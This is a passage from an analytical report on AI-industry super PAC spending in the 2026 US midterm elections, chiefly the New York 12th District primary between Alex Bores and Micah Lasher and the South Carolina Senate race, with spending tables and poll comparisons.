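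The donors could still support the same candidates. A moderate who is skeptical of new business regulation may be useful to Meta on AI, to Airbnb on housing and to Larsen on taxes. Meta can expect such a candidate to be more receptive to its views even if the candidate has said nothing about AI. This makes the effect of the donors' spending on AI law hard to trace, because voters may choose a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI, who may then oppose an AI bill for reasons unrelated to Meta.

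### Whether the authors of AI bills were targets

These committees are not known to have opposed anyone who wrote a state AI bill in a state legislative race. Briceño, Kepner, Cohen and Elward were not legislators, so Meta could not have opposed them for writing AI bills. In choosing which newcomers to support, the committees preferred moderates to union allies.

In Illinois, Meta supported Andrade, who had sponsored the state's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019. The act requires employers to tell job applicants when they use AI to assess recorded interviews. Meta evidently did not oppose every legislator who had sponsored an AI law, though a rule about job interviews affects the company much less than one about its models or data centers.

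State lawmakers who had worked on AI faced hostile spending when they ran for Congress. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, is the clearest example. Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against Illinois state Representative La Shawn Ford, who had supported bills to regulate both AI and crypto, but that Ford still won his congressional primary. His position on AI was probably not the main reason for Fairshake's spending, since the group's money came from crypto companies and at least four other groups also worked against Ford or for his opponents.

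## Which races the federal groups chose and what their ads said

Leading the Future and Public First put more than four fifths of their federal election money into primaries, whereas most outside groups save theirs for the general election. PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026) counted $3.2 billion in independent spending on general elections for Congress by November 13, against $777 million in the primaries. In the autumn, Leading the Future spent mainly on races its candidates were almost certain to win.

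### Where the money went

Sledge published the most detailed account of this pattern in The Intercept five days before the election. He took the networks' spending from FEC records and used independent race ratings to decide which general election races were contested. By his count, the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in New York. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

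That 5 percent is a share of their combined $59 million in direct spending, primaries included, and comes to about $3 million. Leading the Future spent about $2.3 million of that, all of it supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She was the only candidate it supported in a race that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated as competitive. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis.

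Sledge notes that most of the primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, so the other 95 percent did not all go to sure winners. The analysis covers only direct spending, so it leaves out money the networks gave to other groups, such as Public First's $3 million for a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener.

The share of the two networks' spending that went to contested races rose in the last week. According to Stan, Leading the Future had spent about $10 million on the general election by election day, including $4.8 million on Graham. Nearly all of its spending after October 26 therefore seems to have gone to South Carolina, where Graham lost. This brings the contested share to about 8 percent, or slightly more if Public First also added money late.

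The table combines these figures with Citation Needed's totals. The amounts are approximate because the counts have slightly different end dates.

| Independent spending on federal races | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $27 million | $23 million |
| General election | $10 million | At least $1.1 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $19 million | $7.5 million |
| Supporting Democrats other than Bores | $10 million | $2.6 million |
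| On Bores | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million for |

Excluding the Bores race, the two networks together spent about twice as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats. One reason is that Texas, where both were active early, had many open Republican seats. Republicans also controlled both chambers of Congress, so either network needed Republican votes to get a federal law passed or blocked.

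The two networks spent fairly modest sums on most candidates other than Bores. CNBC found that they had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June. Without the $21.3 million for the Bores race, the average for the other 39 was about $580,000. By November, AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to Stan, who cites White's tracker. That total presumably includes smaller groups such as You Can Push Back.

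Some coverage gives the opposite impression because it combines AI money with crypto money. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that most of the races the two industries entered were safe seats, but that nearly three quarters of their money went to competitive ones. Her tracker counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it "Toss-up" or "Lean" (*Election results*). Crypto groups dominate that total. They spent about $72 million on four competitive general election races, more than both AI networks spent on everything.

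### Why a group enters a race

The networks' choices in the early primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois give a fairly good idea of what they wanted, although they rarely explain those choices in detail and one contribution can serve several purposes.

Retirements and Republican-led redistricting left Texas with many open U.S. House seats. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $511,000 on ads for Jessica Steinmann in the safe 8th District, which Representative Morgan Luttrell was leaving. The Texas Tribune reported that her website called for cutting regulations to ensure that the United States dominates China in AI. She won the primary. House members often keep safe seats for a long time, and if Steinmann serves for ten years, the ads will have cost about $51,000 per year.

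The same committee spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober in the race to succeed Representative Michael McCaul, paying for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. A similar sum would be a very small share of the spending in a close Senate race.

In Dallas, Public First's Democratic arm spent close to $150,000 supporting Colin Allred, a former congressman trying to unseat Representative Julie Johnson. Like Public First, Allred wanted export controls on advanced chips and a federal AI framework that leaves state laws in force. Johnson had also called on Congress to regulate AI, but Allred's published positions were closer to Public First's on whether federal law should override state laws.

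**Building a record of wins.** American Mission stayed out of the first round of the Republican primary for an open seat based in Lubbock. After Tom Sell took 40 percent of the vote, more than double anyone else's share, the committee spent about $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff. By waiting, it backed a strong favorite but gave up the chance to help him when the result was less certain. Fox News listed Sell among the candidates Leading the Future supported because they opposed a patchwork of state AI rules.

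After the early primaries, Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, in districts that Fox News called reliably Republican. Trump had already endorsed two of the three. Zac Moffatt, one of the network's two leaders, said recent success had allowed it "to expand our footprint." In April, Shaw (2026) reported in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* that industry groups had won nearly every race they had entered. Those wins are weaker evidence of the groups' influence if some of the candidates were already far ahead.

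None of the three early states offers a clear example of Leading the Future punishing an opponent. By Citation Needed's count, Bores was the only candidate it spent money to oppose. It came closest in Illinois, where it spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean, a former Democratic congresswoman, defeat several rivals whom Fox News described as "far-left." Fox News also said Bean opposed a state-by-state patchwork of AI rules. Supporting a rival can keep a likely critic out of Congress without giving that critic the publicity of an attack.

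In all of these cases, the networks mostly chose candidates who already agreed with them. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits" rather than to change minds. He added that new members may have little influence over which bills advance, since that depends on committee seats and on which party has the majority.

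Candidates' views did not always closely match those of the groups backing them. Public First's Republican arm spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, who was running for a Houston-area seat. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform rules across the country and would help turn Trump's AI framework into law. The framework would have Congress override state AI laws deemed too burdensome, a position much closer to Leading the Future's than to Public First's. The White House released it only in March, so Public First may not have known her view when it started spending. It may also have valued her support for "safeguards," or simply wanted a Republican who was willing to talk with it.

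### What the ads talked about

Voters would have learned little of this from the ads. Both networks ran their first ads in Texas and North Carolina, and NBC News found no reference to AI in them. Political Bytes (2026) listed immigration and health care as typical subjects. In March, The Texas Tribune concluded that most ads from AI super PACs did not explicitly mention AI.

The pattern lasted into the autumn. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates, using Google's public archive of political ads. She found that the ads often did not mention AI and that both networks changed their attitude to Trump depending on the audience.

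| Candidate | Who paid | What the ad emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | American Mission (Leading the Future) | A "MAGA warrior" and "Trump conservative" |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah | Think Big (Leading the Future) | He "fought back against MAGA" |
| Jessica Steinmann, Republican, Texas | American Mission (Leading the Future) | Support for police, a lower cost of living and "American innovation" |
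| Carlos De La Cruz, Republican, Texas | Defending Our Values (Public First) | Support for Trump |
| Colin Allred, Democrat, Texas | Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | Criticism of Trump |

Donors to Leading the Future helped pay for ads praising a Trump loyalist in Texas and a Trump opponent in Utah. Public First also funded both kinds of ads within a single state.

Some ads came close to mentioning AI. Gober's mentioned technology investment in Texas that would "defeat China," and viewers who knew who had paid for Steinmann's ad could take its promise to advance "American innovation" as a reference to AI. Other ads could have come from almost any group. An AI-funded ad for Oregon congresswoman Val Hoyle, quoted by ArcaMax, said, "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down."

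These examples show that the ads often didn't mention AI, but a few memorable ads can't establish how much of the advertising was about immigration, Trump or living costs. An ad about Trump may also mention the border or prices, so a count would depend on whether each ad can have more than one topic.

### Why a group avoids its own issue

Few primary voters choose a House candidate because of AI policy, so ads about it are unlikely to change many votes. A Republican who knows nothing about five candidates can learn something useful from the words "Trump conservative," but would need much more explanation to care whether Congress or the state legislature should regulate AI developers. The networks can choose candidates for their positions on AI and advertise them on other issues, as Fairshake had done with crypto.

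Leading the Future's cause was also unpopular. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. An ad praising a candidate for supporting the AI industry might well have helped the opponent.

Mentioning AI could also lead voters to ask who had paid for an ad. Data for Progress polled more than 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, and about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC, Bot Mutiny reported. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, commissioned the poll, and people often exaggerate how much a single fact would affect their vote. But even a much smaller effect would give a committee good reason to choose a name that doesn't mention AI, such as American Mission, and to run ads about other issues.

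Unpopularity is a weaker explanation for why Public First's ads for Allred and De La Cruz didn't mention AI, because most voters say they want more regulation of AI. The group probably left it out because Trump mattered more to primary voters. Its links to Anthropic may also have contributed, since voters who dislike AI companies may not care which one is asking for safeguards. The network did mention AI elsewhere, including in the issue ad where its nonprofit asked Representative Josh Gottheimer to support AI safeguards.

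Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found paid ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. Between 2020 and 2024, only two ads from Democrats and their allies mentioned Big Tech. The group wants Democrats to run on this message, and its count includes ads about data centers and billionaires as well as AI, but it is still good evidence that many campaigns thought the subject would help them. One of the ads attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina's 1st District, for her support from an AI super PAC. Leading the Future had helped her win a crowded primary in March with a six-figure ad purchase, and her opponents could use that support against her in the autumn.

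### The retreat after June

By late October the two networks had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, a sixth of what they had spent in the primaries. In the spring both had seemed to be preparing for a larger autumn campaign. Axios reported in April that AI super PACs were building up cash and laying the groundwork for competitive races. In July, when Leading the Future's main account held $31 million, Axios suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead.

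Leading the Future had favored safe seats all along, but its money could influence who held them mainly in the primaries. Half a million dollars could help decide the March primary in a Republican district in Texas, and with it who would represent the district. By October the nominee was almost certain to win, so the same sum could buy goodwill and add a victory to the group's record, but it would have very little influence on the result. Gottheimer's New Jersey seat, which forecasters rated as solidly Democratic, drew $512,385 in general election support from AI and crypto super PACs, according to White's tracker.

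Sledge attributes this to public hostility. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." The timing fits, because opposition to data centers grew during the year and candidates increasingly made an issue of AI money. But if Leading the Future mainly feared a backlash, it had little reason to put nearly all of its last-week money into a close South Carolina race where the Democrat was already calling its candidate "Data Center Darline."

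The network may also have been saving money. It still had just over $20 million after the election, which could serve as a warning to the new Congress. Its main donors had given nothing since February, so it had good reason to be careful. Saving money would explain the size of the autumn campaign better than the choice of races, since $10 million could have gone to close contests instead of safe ones.

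A third possibility is that the network never intended to get involved in many general elections. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said in an article carried by News Times (2026) that the AI groups were following the crypto industry's recent strategy. That strategy includes spending small sums on likely winners. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the goal may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress," since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. A group that needs both parties also has a reason to stay out of the races that decide which of them controls Congress, because helping one party antagonizes the other.

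But crypto groups, the supposed model for the AI networks, spent tens of millions of dollars on close general elections in the same year. The AI networks copied the cheaper part of the method, spending on primaries in safe seats, and mostly left out the close general elections. They probably planned to favor safe seats, since the preference was visible from the first primaries in Texas. They probably did not plan such a small autumn campaign, which public hostility and uncertain funding could both plausibly explain. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

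Public First spent nothing directly on general election races until the last days of October, although a spokesperson told The Intercept that the group was still trying to support "strong advocates for AI regulation." Its super PACs had little money left after the Bores race, and the group may have had less to spend on elections than it had raised, because it could not spend Anthropic's gifts on campaigns.

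## The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a House seat in Manhattan. New York's 12th District runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to WYSU. Democrats have a seven-to-one advantage there. Jerry Nadler's retirement after 34 years in Congress drew eight Democrats onto the primary ballot.

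Two of the candidates were members of the State Assembly, Alex Bores from the East Side and Micah Lasher from the West Side. Their best-known rivals, neither of whom had run for office before, were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who had become a prominent critic of Trump.

### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores is a former computer engineer who became known in Albany for the RAISE Act. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that he consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill and dropped a requirement for outside safety audits, which he said the industry refused to accept. The super PAC targeted him despite this compromise.

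On November 17, 2025, while Governor Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, as quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores said the donors had pledged $10 million to stop him. (TechCrunch wrote of a "multibillion-dollar effort," which must be a slip, since the network never claimed to have raised more than a small fraction of that.)

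Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, argued in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday that it was a strange district to target because it is very liberal and many of the network's donors support Trump. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Even if Leading the Future ended Bores's campaign, it had little chance of replacing him with someone who opposed AI rules.

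The choice makes more sense as a warning. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress said such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). For that purpose, defeating Bores mattered more than the views of whoever beat him.

### What the attack ads said

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent $118,000 against Bores in 2025 and $1.3 million early in 2026, according to LittleSis, a database that tracks connections among powerful people. An early ad argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation. Unlike most AI super PAC ads that year, the ad was openly about AI.

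Later ads focused on Bores's past jobs and his record in Albany, according to AI Directory. Bores had worked for Palantir and says he quit during Trump's first term because of the company's work on immigration enforcement. Palantir was a more promising subject for ads than state regulation in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, but it was awkward for Leading the Future, whose donors included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

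Before the ads appeared, Bores was already working through the most likely attacks and thought they would have little to do with AI policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

### What Bores gained from the attacks

Bores quickly used the November announcement in a fundraising appeal, according to Particle's *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. He was still using it a week before the vote, when he published an article about the $10 million Silicon Valley was spending against him (listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores*, 2026). The attacks made him nationally known. WNYC's *How Big AI money is shaping the marquee Manhattan congressional primary* suggested that by attacking first, his opponents may also have given a little-known assemblymember a reputation for standing up to the AI industry.

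The effect on his own fundraising is harder to see, since campaign filings don't show which donors gave because of the attacks. His campaign had raised about $3.7 million by June 3, more than Lasher's $2.6 million but less than Schlossberg's $3.9 million or Conway's $6.6 million.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists about $357,000 in donations to him from employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, roughly a tenth of what he raised. OpenAI's employees gave him $57,500, although the company's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors behind the ads against him.

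### The money that came to his defense

Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, entered the race in February with $450,000. By then Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In early March, attack spending stood at $1.95 million, more than three times the about $600,000 in support from the safety-aligned groups.

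Spending for Bores then overtook spending against him. Around the start of June, Transformer's tracker showed $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him. By the end, his supporters had spent $19.3 million and Think Big had spent $8.2 million. The two sides therefore spent about two thirds of the AI money in the race in roughly the last three weeks.

Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire behind You Can Push Back, said his decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates, Newsday reported. OpenAI denies that it directs Leading the Future. But Larsen's statement is good evidence that the super PAC's attack prompted some of the spending that later countered it.

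Bores's rivals could use this support against him. At a debate on June 4, Lasher accused him of telling only half the story, saying that Anthropic was spending $1 million to elect him and a crypto billionaire another $3.5 million, according to Fortune (2026). The $1 million figure matches a personal gift from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Anthropic says it barred the use of its own money in elections. But Lasher was right about the larger point, and even understated it, because AI donors were by then spending more for Bores than against him.

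Schlossberg called Bores's proposals "a dream come true" for technology companies and told him he was caught in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Vlasto similarly accused Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds of paying to send Bores to Congress.

Brad Carson replied that Public First had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. He called the contest a fight between "two philosophical movements." Bores said much the same. But Bores had presented himself as the underdog against technology billionaires, and now one of them was paying for his ads, which could understandably have confused some voters.

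### Bloomberg's money for Lasher

Lasher had more traditional support. He had worked for Nadler, for Michael Bloomberg when Bloomberg was mayor, and for Hochul as her director of policy, and all three endorsed him. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, before most of the advertising began.

In March Bloomberg planned to put about $5 million into a new super PAC, Stand for New York, according to Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race*, but he eventually spent twice that. The committee's filings show that it had spent $2 million for Lasher by March 26 (Stand for New York PAC, 2026) and $8.5 million by June 9. Bloomberg was its only donor, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026).

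Micah Lasher's campaign used the *Media* page of its website, in effect, to tell outside groups what to say about him, as other campaigns did with their red boxes. The campaign said on the page that Lasher had written legislation to stop super PAC spending and believed that "pages like this shouldn't exist," and then set out his message on Trump, immigration enforcement and the cost of living.

Bloomberg spent more on the race than Leading the Future did, and almost four times what Lasher's own campaign had raised by early June. But his spending gets little attention in accounts of the race as a battle between AI companies.

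### Adding up the spending

AI groups spent $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him, a total of $27.41 million, according to AInauten's summary of FEC data, *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Gothamist put total outside spending at more than $39 million. The table combines these totals with the figures for individual groups. The amounts for smaller groups are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting the larger groups' amounts from the totals.

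| Group | Main source of money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First network | Support Bores | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | Support Bores | $3.5 million |
| DREAM NYC and smaller groups | Various donors | Support Bores | About $2.6 million |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Oppose Bores | $8.2 million |
| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | Support Lasher | $10 million |
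| Other outside groups | Not itemized | Various | About $1.5 million or more |
| Total | | | More than $39 million |

News outlets' totals conflict mostly because they counted different groups or counted at different times. The $13 million figure for Bores in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* covers only Public First's network. West Side Spirit's $11 million figure for the same network probably leaves out the last few days. The $19 million figure adds Larsen's group, DREAM NYC and the other safety-aligned committees.

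The $15 million reported in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) covers ads on both sides, not just those supporting Bores, and includes only spending by groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparable final total is $21.3 million, so NPR, which produced the article, was presumably using earlier filings.

The totals of $26 million and $27 million cover all the AI groups, as of slightly different dates. Xoomar's *$27 Million AI Super PACs Invade a Manhattan House Race* gives $27.83 million, which may include one more small group. West Side Spirit describes $27 million as the total from all super PACs, but that can't be right, because the AI groups alone account for about that much, without Bloomberg's $10 million.

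After the vote, Bores said that his opponents had spent "over $10 million" against him (Moore, 2026, *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*). The network may have pledged that much, but Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows $8.16 million in reported spending, still more than five times what Think Big spent on any other candidate.

### Whether the polls moved with the ads

The earliest public poll dates from February 2026, after Leading the Future had named Bores as its target and the attack ads had started running, so nobody can compare his support before and after the campaign against him.

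Polls from the end of February also disagree about Bores's standing. A Public Policy Polling (2026) survey for Public First had him in first place with 20 percent, and Carson said that after almost $2 million in attacks, "the result is that he's leading the primary." Leading the Future's poll, taken the same week, had Bores at 11 percent, far behind Schlossberg, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Conway's campaign also found Bores at 11 percent, according to GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026).

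Two later polls had no connection to a candidate or an AI group. Emerson College Polling surveyed likely primary voters in May for a local television station. According to PoliticsNY's *NY-12* (2026), Siena College polled voters aged 50 and older in June for AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, which released the results on June 11. The table also includes two surveys by Hart Research (2026). All figures except sample sizes are percentages.

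| Dates, 2026 | Pollster | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 9 | 8 | 23 | 33 |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 300 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 36 |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling, for Public First | 608 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 30 |
| February 25–March 2 | GQR, for Conway | 500 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 33 |
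| March 9–13 | Hart Research | 404 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 31 |
| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | 300 | 19 | 28 | 20 | 23 |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | 400 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 910 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| May 12–14 | GQR, for Conway | 500 | 26 | 23 | 14 | 20, including other candidates |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College Polling | 425 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 32 |
| Released June 11 | AARP, ages 50 and older only | 416 | 21 | 32 | 9 | 21 |
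| June 23 | Primary result | 107,890 votes | 34.9 | 38.9 | 10.9 | |

Support for Bores rose from 9 percent in early February to 35 percent in June. Lasher, whom no AI group attacked, rose more, from 8 percent to 39. Both men gained as Schlossberg lost support and undecided voters made up their minds, so Bores's rise does not by itself show that the attacks made him popular.

Comparing each pollster's surveys only with its own earlier ones removes some of the differences in method. In Hart's surveys, Bores rose by two points between March and May and Lasher by six. In GQR's, Bores rose by 15 and Lasher by 12, partly because fewer people were undecided. With margins of error of four or five points, neither pair of surveys clearly shows either candidate gaining on the other.

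In Hart's March survey, Bores and Lasher each had a positive rating from 37 percent of voters, but 17 percent had a negative view of Bores and only 6 percent had a negative view of Lasher. The attack ads may have caused some of that difference. But Bores was also better known than Lasher, so more voters had an opinion of him. Schlossberg and Conway had even higher negative ratings, at 22 and 25 percent, without a comparable campaign against them.

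The largest gap in the evidence is in June, because most of the AI money came after Emerson's poll, the last public poll of the whole electorate. Lasher led by two points in that poll and won by four. The two-point change is consistent with ads that had no effect, with large effects that cancelled out, or with a modest advantage for Lasher that had nothing to do with AI.

The AARP poll can't fill the gap because it excluded everyone under 50. It does suggest that Bores was weak among older voters, and on election day he did best in the younger parts of the district, such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

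### The vote on June 23

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes, 41,940 to 37,637. Schlossberg finished a distant third. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably and did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, where Bores had hoped to be strong. Lasher won the seat in November.

AI groups spent about $254 for every vote cast in the primary. The groups supporting Bores spent $512 for each vote he received, and Bloomberg spent $238 for each of Lasher's. At that level of spending, voters had probably seen so many ads that another million dollars made little difference to either side.

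In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg noted that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores.

### Why the race was a poor experiment

Bores's defeat in the 12th District is weak evidence of Leading the Future's power. It would be stronger evidence if he had faced one opponent who was against AI regulation and only Leading the Future had spent money, but almost none of this was true.

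Voters who wanted stricter AI rules could choose either leading candidate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. A vote for him may also have had little to do with AI. Rogelberg cites a national survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. Older voters in the AARP poll cared most about Social Security and the cost of living.

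Lasher, who won, was also a strong candidate for reasons unrelated to the AI spending. Transformer reported that he was already well ahead in prediction markets in early March, when the two AI networks had spent only about 12 percent of their eventual total on the race.

Endorsements from party leaders didn't guarantee a win that night, though. Moore reported that elsewhere in the city, voters ousted two sitting House Democrats, and a third candidate lost despite the retiring member's support. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had endorsed the winners of all three races, but he stayed out of the 12th. Emerson had found that 66 percent of Democratic primary voters there approved of him, compared with close to 80 percent in the two other districts it polled. Voters in the 12th were probably more receptive to a candidate with Lasher's connections.

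The crowded field makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one campaign. More than a quarter of voters chose someone other than Lasher or Bores. Schlossberg lost about half of his early support, and there is no public data on where those voters went. If more of them preferred Lasher for his experience, that alone could explain the margin.

The spending on each side was also nearly equal. Bores had $19.3 million in outside support, while Think Big's attacks and Bloomberg's ads for Lasher totaled $18.2 million. So the race can't show what $8 million in attacks would do to a candidate without wealthy defenders, as most state legislators would be.

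A further problem is that the attacks helped bring in support for Bores. Think Big's ads may have lost Bores votes among the people who watched them, while Leading the Future's decision to target him may have gained him votes overall by making him famous and attracting Larsen's money and at least some of Public First's. An estimate of the ads' effect would therefore not settle whether the network should have attacked him.

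### How each side explained the result

Vlasto told Axios only that Leading the Future would continue to support candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." NOTUS counted the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive election, which is fair if its goal was simply to stop Bores. The result is harder to call a policy victory, because the winner also supported the law that had made Bores a target.

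Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the network's silence was revealing. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he told Axios. He may be right, but the silence is weak evidence. Even if Vlasto believed the ads had worked, celebrating would have drawn attention to Lasher's views on AI and to an unpopular industry's part in the race.

Calvin also argued that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." No public polls are old enough to check the first claim. The second is plausible, since few state legislators get national coverage in a House primary, and Bores got a lot because of who was attacking him. But he was already a serious candidate with a record and money of his own, and Lasher's rise shows how much a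 little-known assemblymember could gain in this race without a backlash.

A week before the vote, Public First's Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way." He had a good case on policy, but his claim is hard to reconcile with the $13.2 million his network spent on Bores. Kovacevich gave a more convincing explanation, telling Rogelberg that the group wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion." It couldn't say that after Bores lost.

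Bores blamed his opponents' money for the loss but said they had failed in their larger aim of making people afraid and had "learned just how ready people are to push back." His 37,637 votes show that a candidate could take on the AI industry and remain competitive, at least with $19 million in outside help. Nobody published a survey asking his voters why they chose him, so it is unclear how many of them meant to push back.

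AInauten called the fight a draw. That seems about right as a description of what the two networks got for their money, but the money may still have had an effect. Bores would have won if 2,152 people who voted for Lasher, 2 percent of the electorate, had chosen him instead. Think Big's ads, Bloomberg's money or Nadler's endorsement could each have moved that many people. Bores might also have lost by much more without the ads supporting him. Moore wrote that it was unclear whether the attention had brought Bores closer to victory or further from it, and nothing published since has settled the question.

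## Candidates who campaigned against AI money

Alex Bores used Leading the Future's attack to raise money and get national attention. Other candidates made AI money an issue later in the year, including some whom no AI group had attacked. In the best-known example, Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina after nicknaming her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline."

### How the donor becomes the issue

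A candidate can look up a super PAC's donors in its public filings and tell voters that two venture capitalists and the president of OpenAI are trying to choose their representative. The super PAC's ad was probably about immigration or taxes, so this reply shifts the debate to a subject the group had avoided. Reporters can cover the conflict and the growing amount spent, and supporters have a reason to donate before the next ad runs.

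Campaigning against AI money works best when voters already dislike the industry and can see its effects where they live. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) suggests that Andrews's nickname for Graham might have done little harm two years earlier, when data centers still sounded like promising economic development. A Heatmap News poll cited by Common Dreams supports this. It found that Americans opposed data centers by 71 percent to 21, a net shift of 49 points in one year, so opinion had been almost evenly divided before.

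### "Data Center Darline"

Darline Graham took over the South Carolina Senate seat of her brother, Lindsey Graham, after his sudden death. She then faced a special Republican primary on August 11 and a runoff. Annie Andrews, a doctor, was already the Democratic nominee. Data centers were a local dispute before most of the AI money arrived. Statehouse Report's *On Annie Andrews, data centers, Arkansas trip* (2026) covered the state's data center fights in the same August issue as Andrews's campaign.

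By late September, Andrews's campaign had a website named after the nickname, *Data Center Darline* (2026). It opened with a quote from Graham, "We have to have data centers." The campaign listed how much a pro-AI super PAC had spent on her and named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the PAC's donors. It also described a nearly $3 billion data center project in Spartanburg that residents were fighting in court.

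The campaign accused Graham of supporting nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers as one of her first acts in the Senate, but this claim looks doubtful. An article the campaign linked as evidence is about Trump's 2025 tax law, which Congress passed before she became a senator, so it's unclear which vote the campaign meant.

The amount of AI money behind Graham depends on who counted it and when.

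| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1.1 million | *Data Center Darline*, late September | One pro-AI super PAC |
| About $2.3 million | Sledge, through October 26 | General election only |
| $4.5 million | Rouhandeh, October 30 | The whole election cycle |
| Nearly $4.1 million | White, November 4 | Runoff and general election |
| $4.8 million | Stan, November 5 | Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future |

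The runoff can't explain the gap between the last two figures, because White's lower figure already includes it. Her tracker may have missed some late filings. The $4.8 million figure is probably closer to the final total, since it is the most recent and Rouhandeh had already found $4.5 million before the election. If the $4.8 million also includes runoff spending, Leading the Future spent somewhat less on Graham in the last week than the rise from $2.3 million to $4.8 million suggests.

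### Other reasons Graham lost

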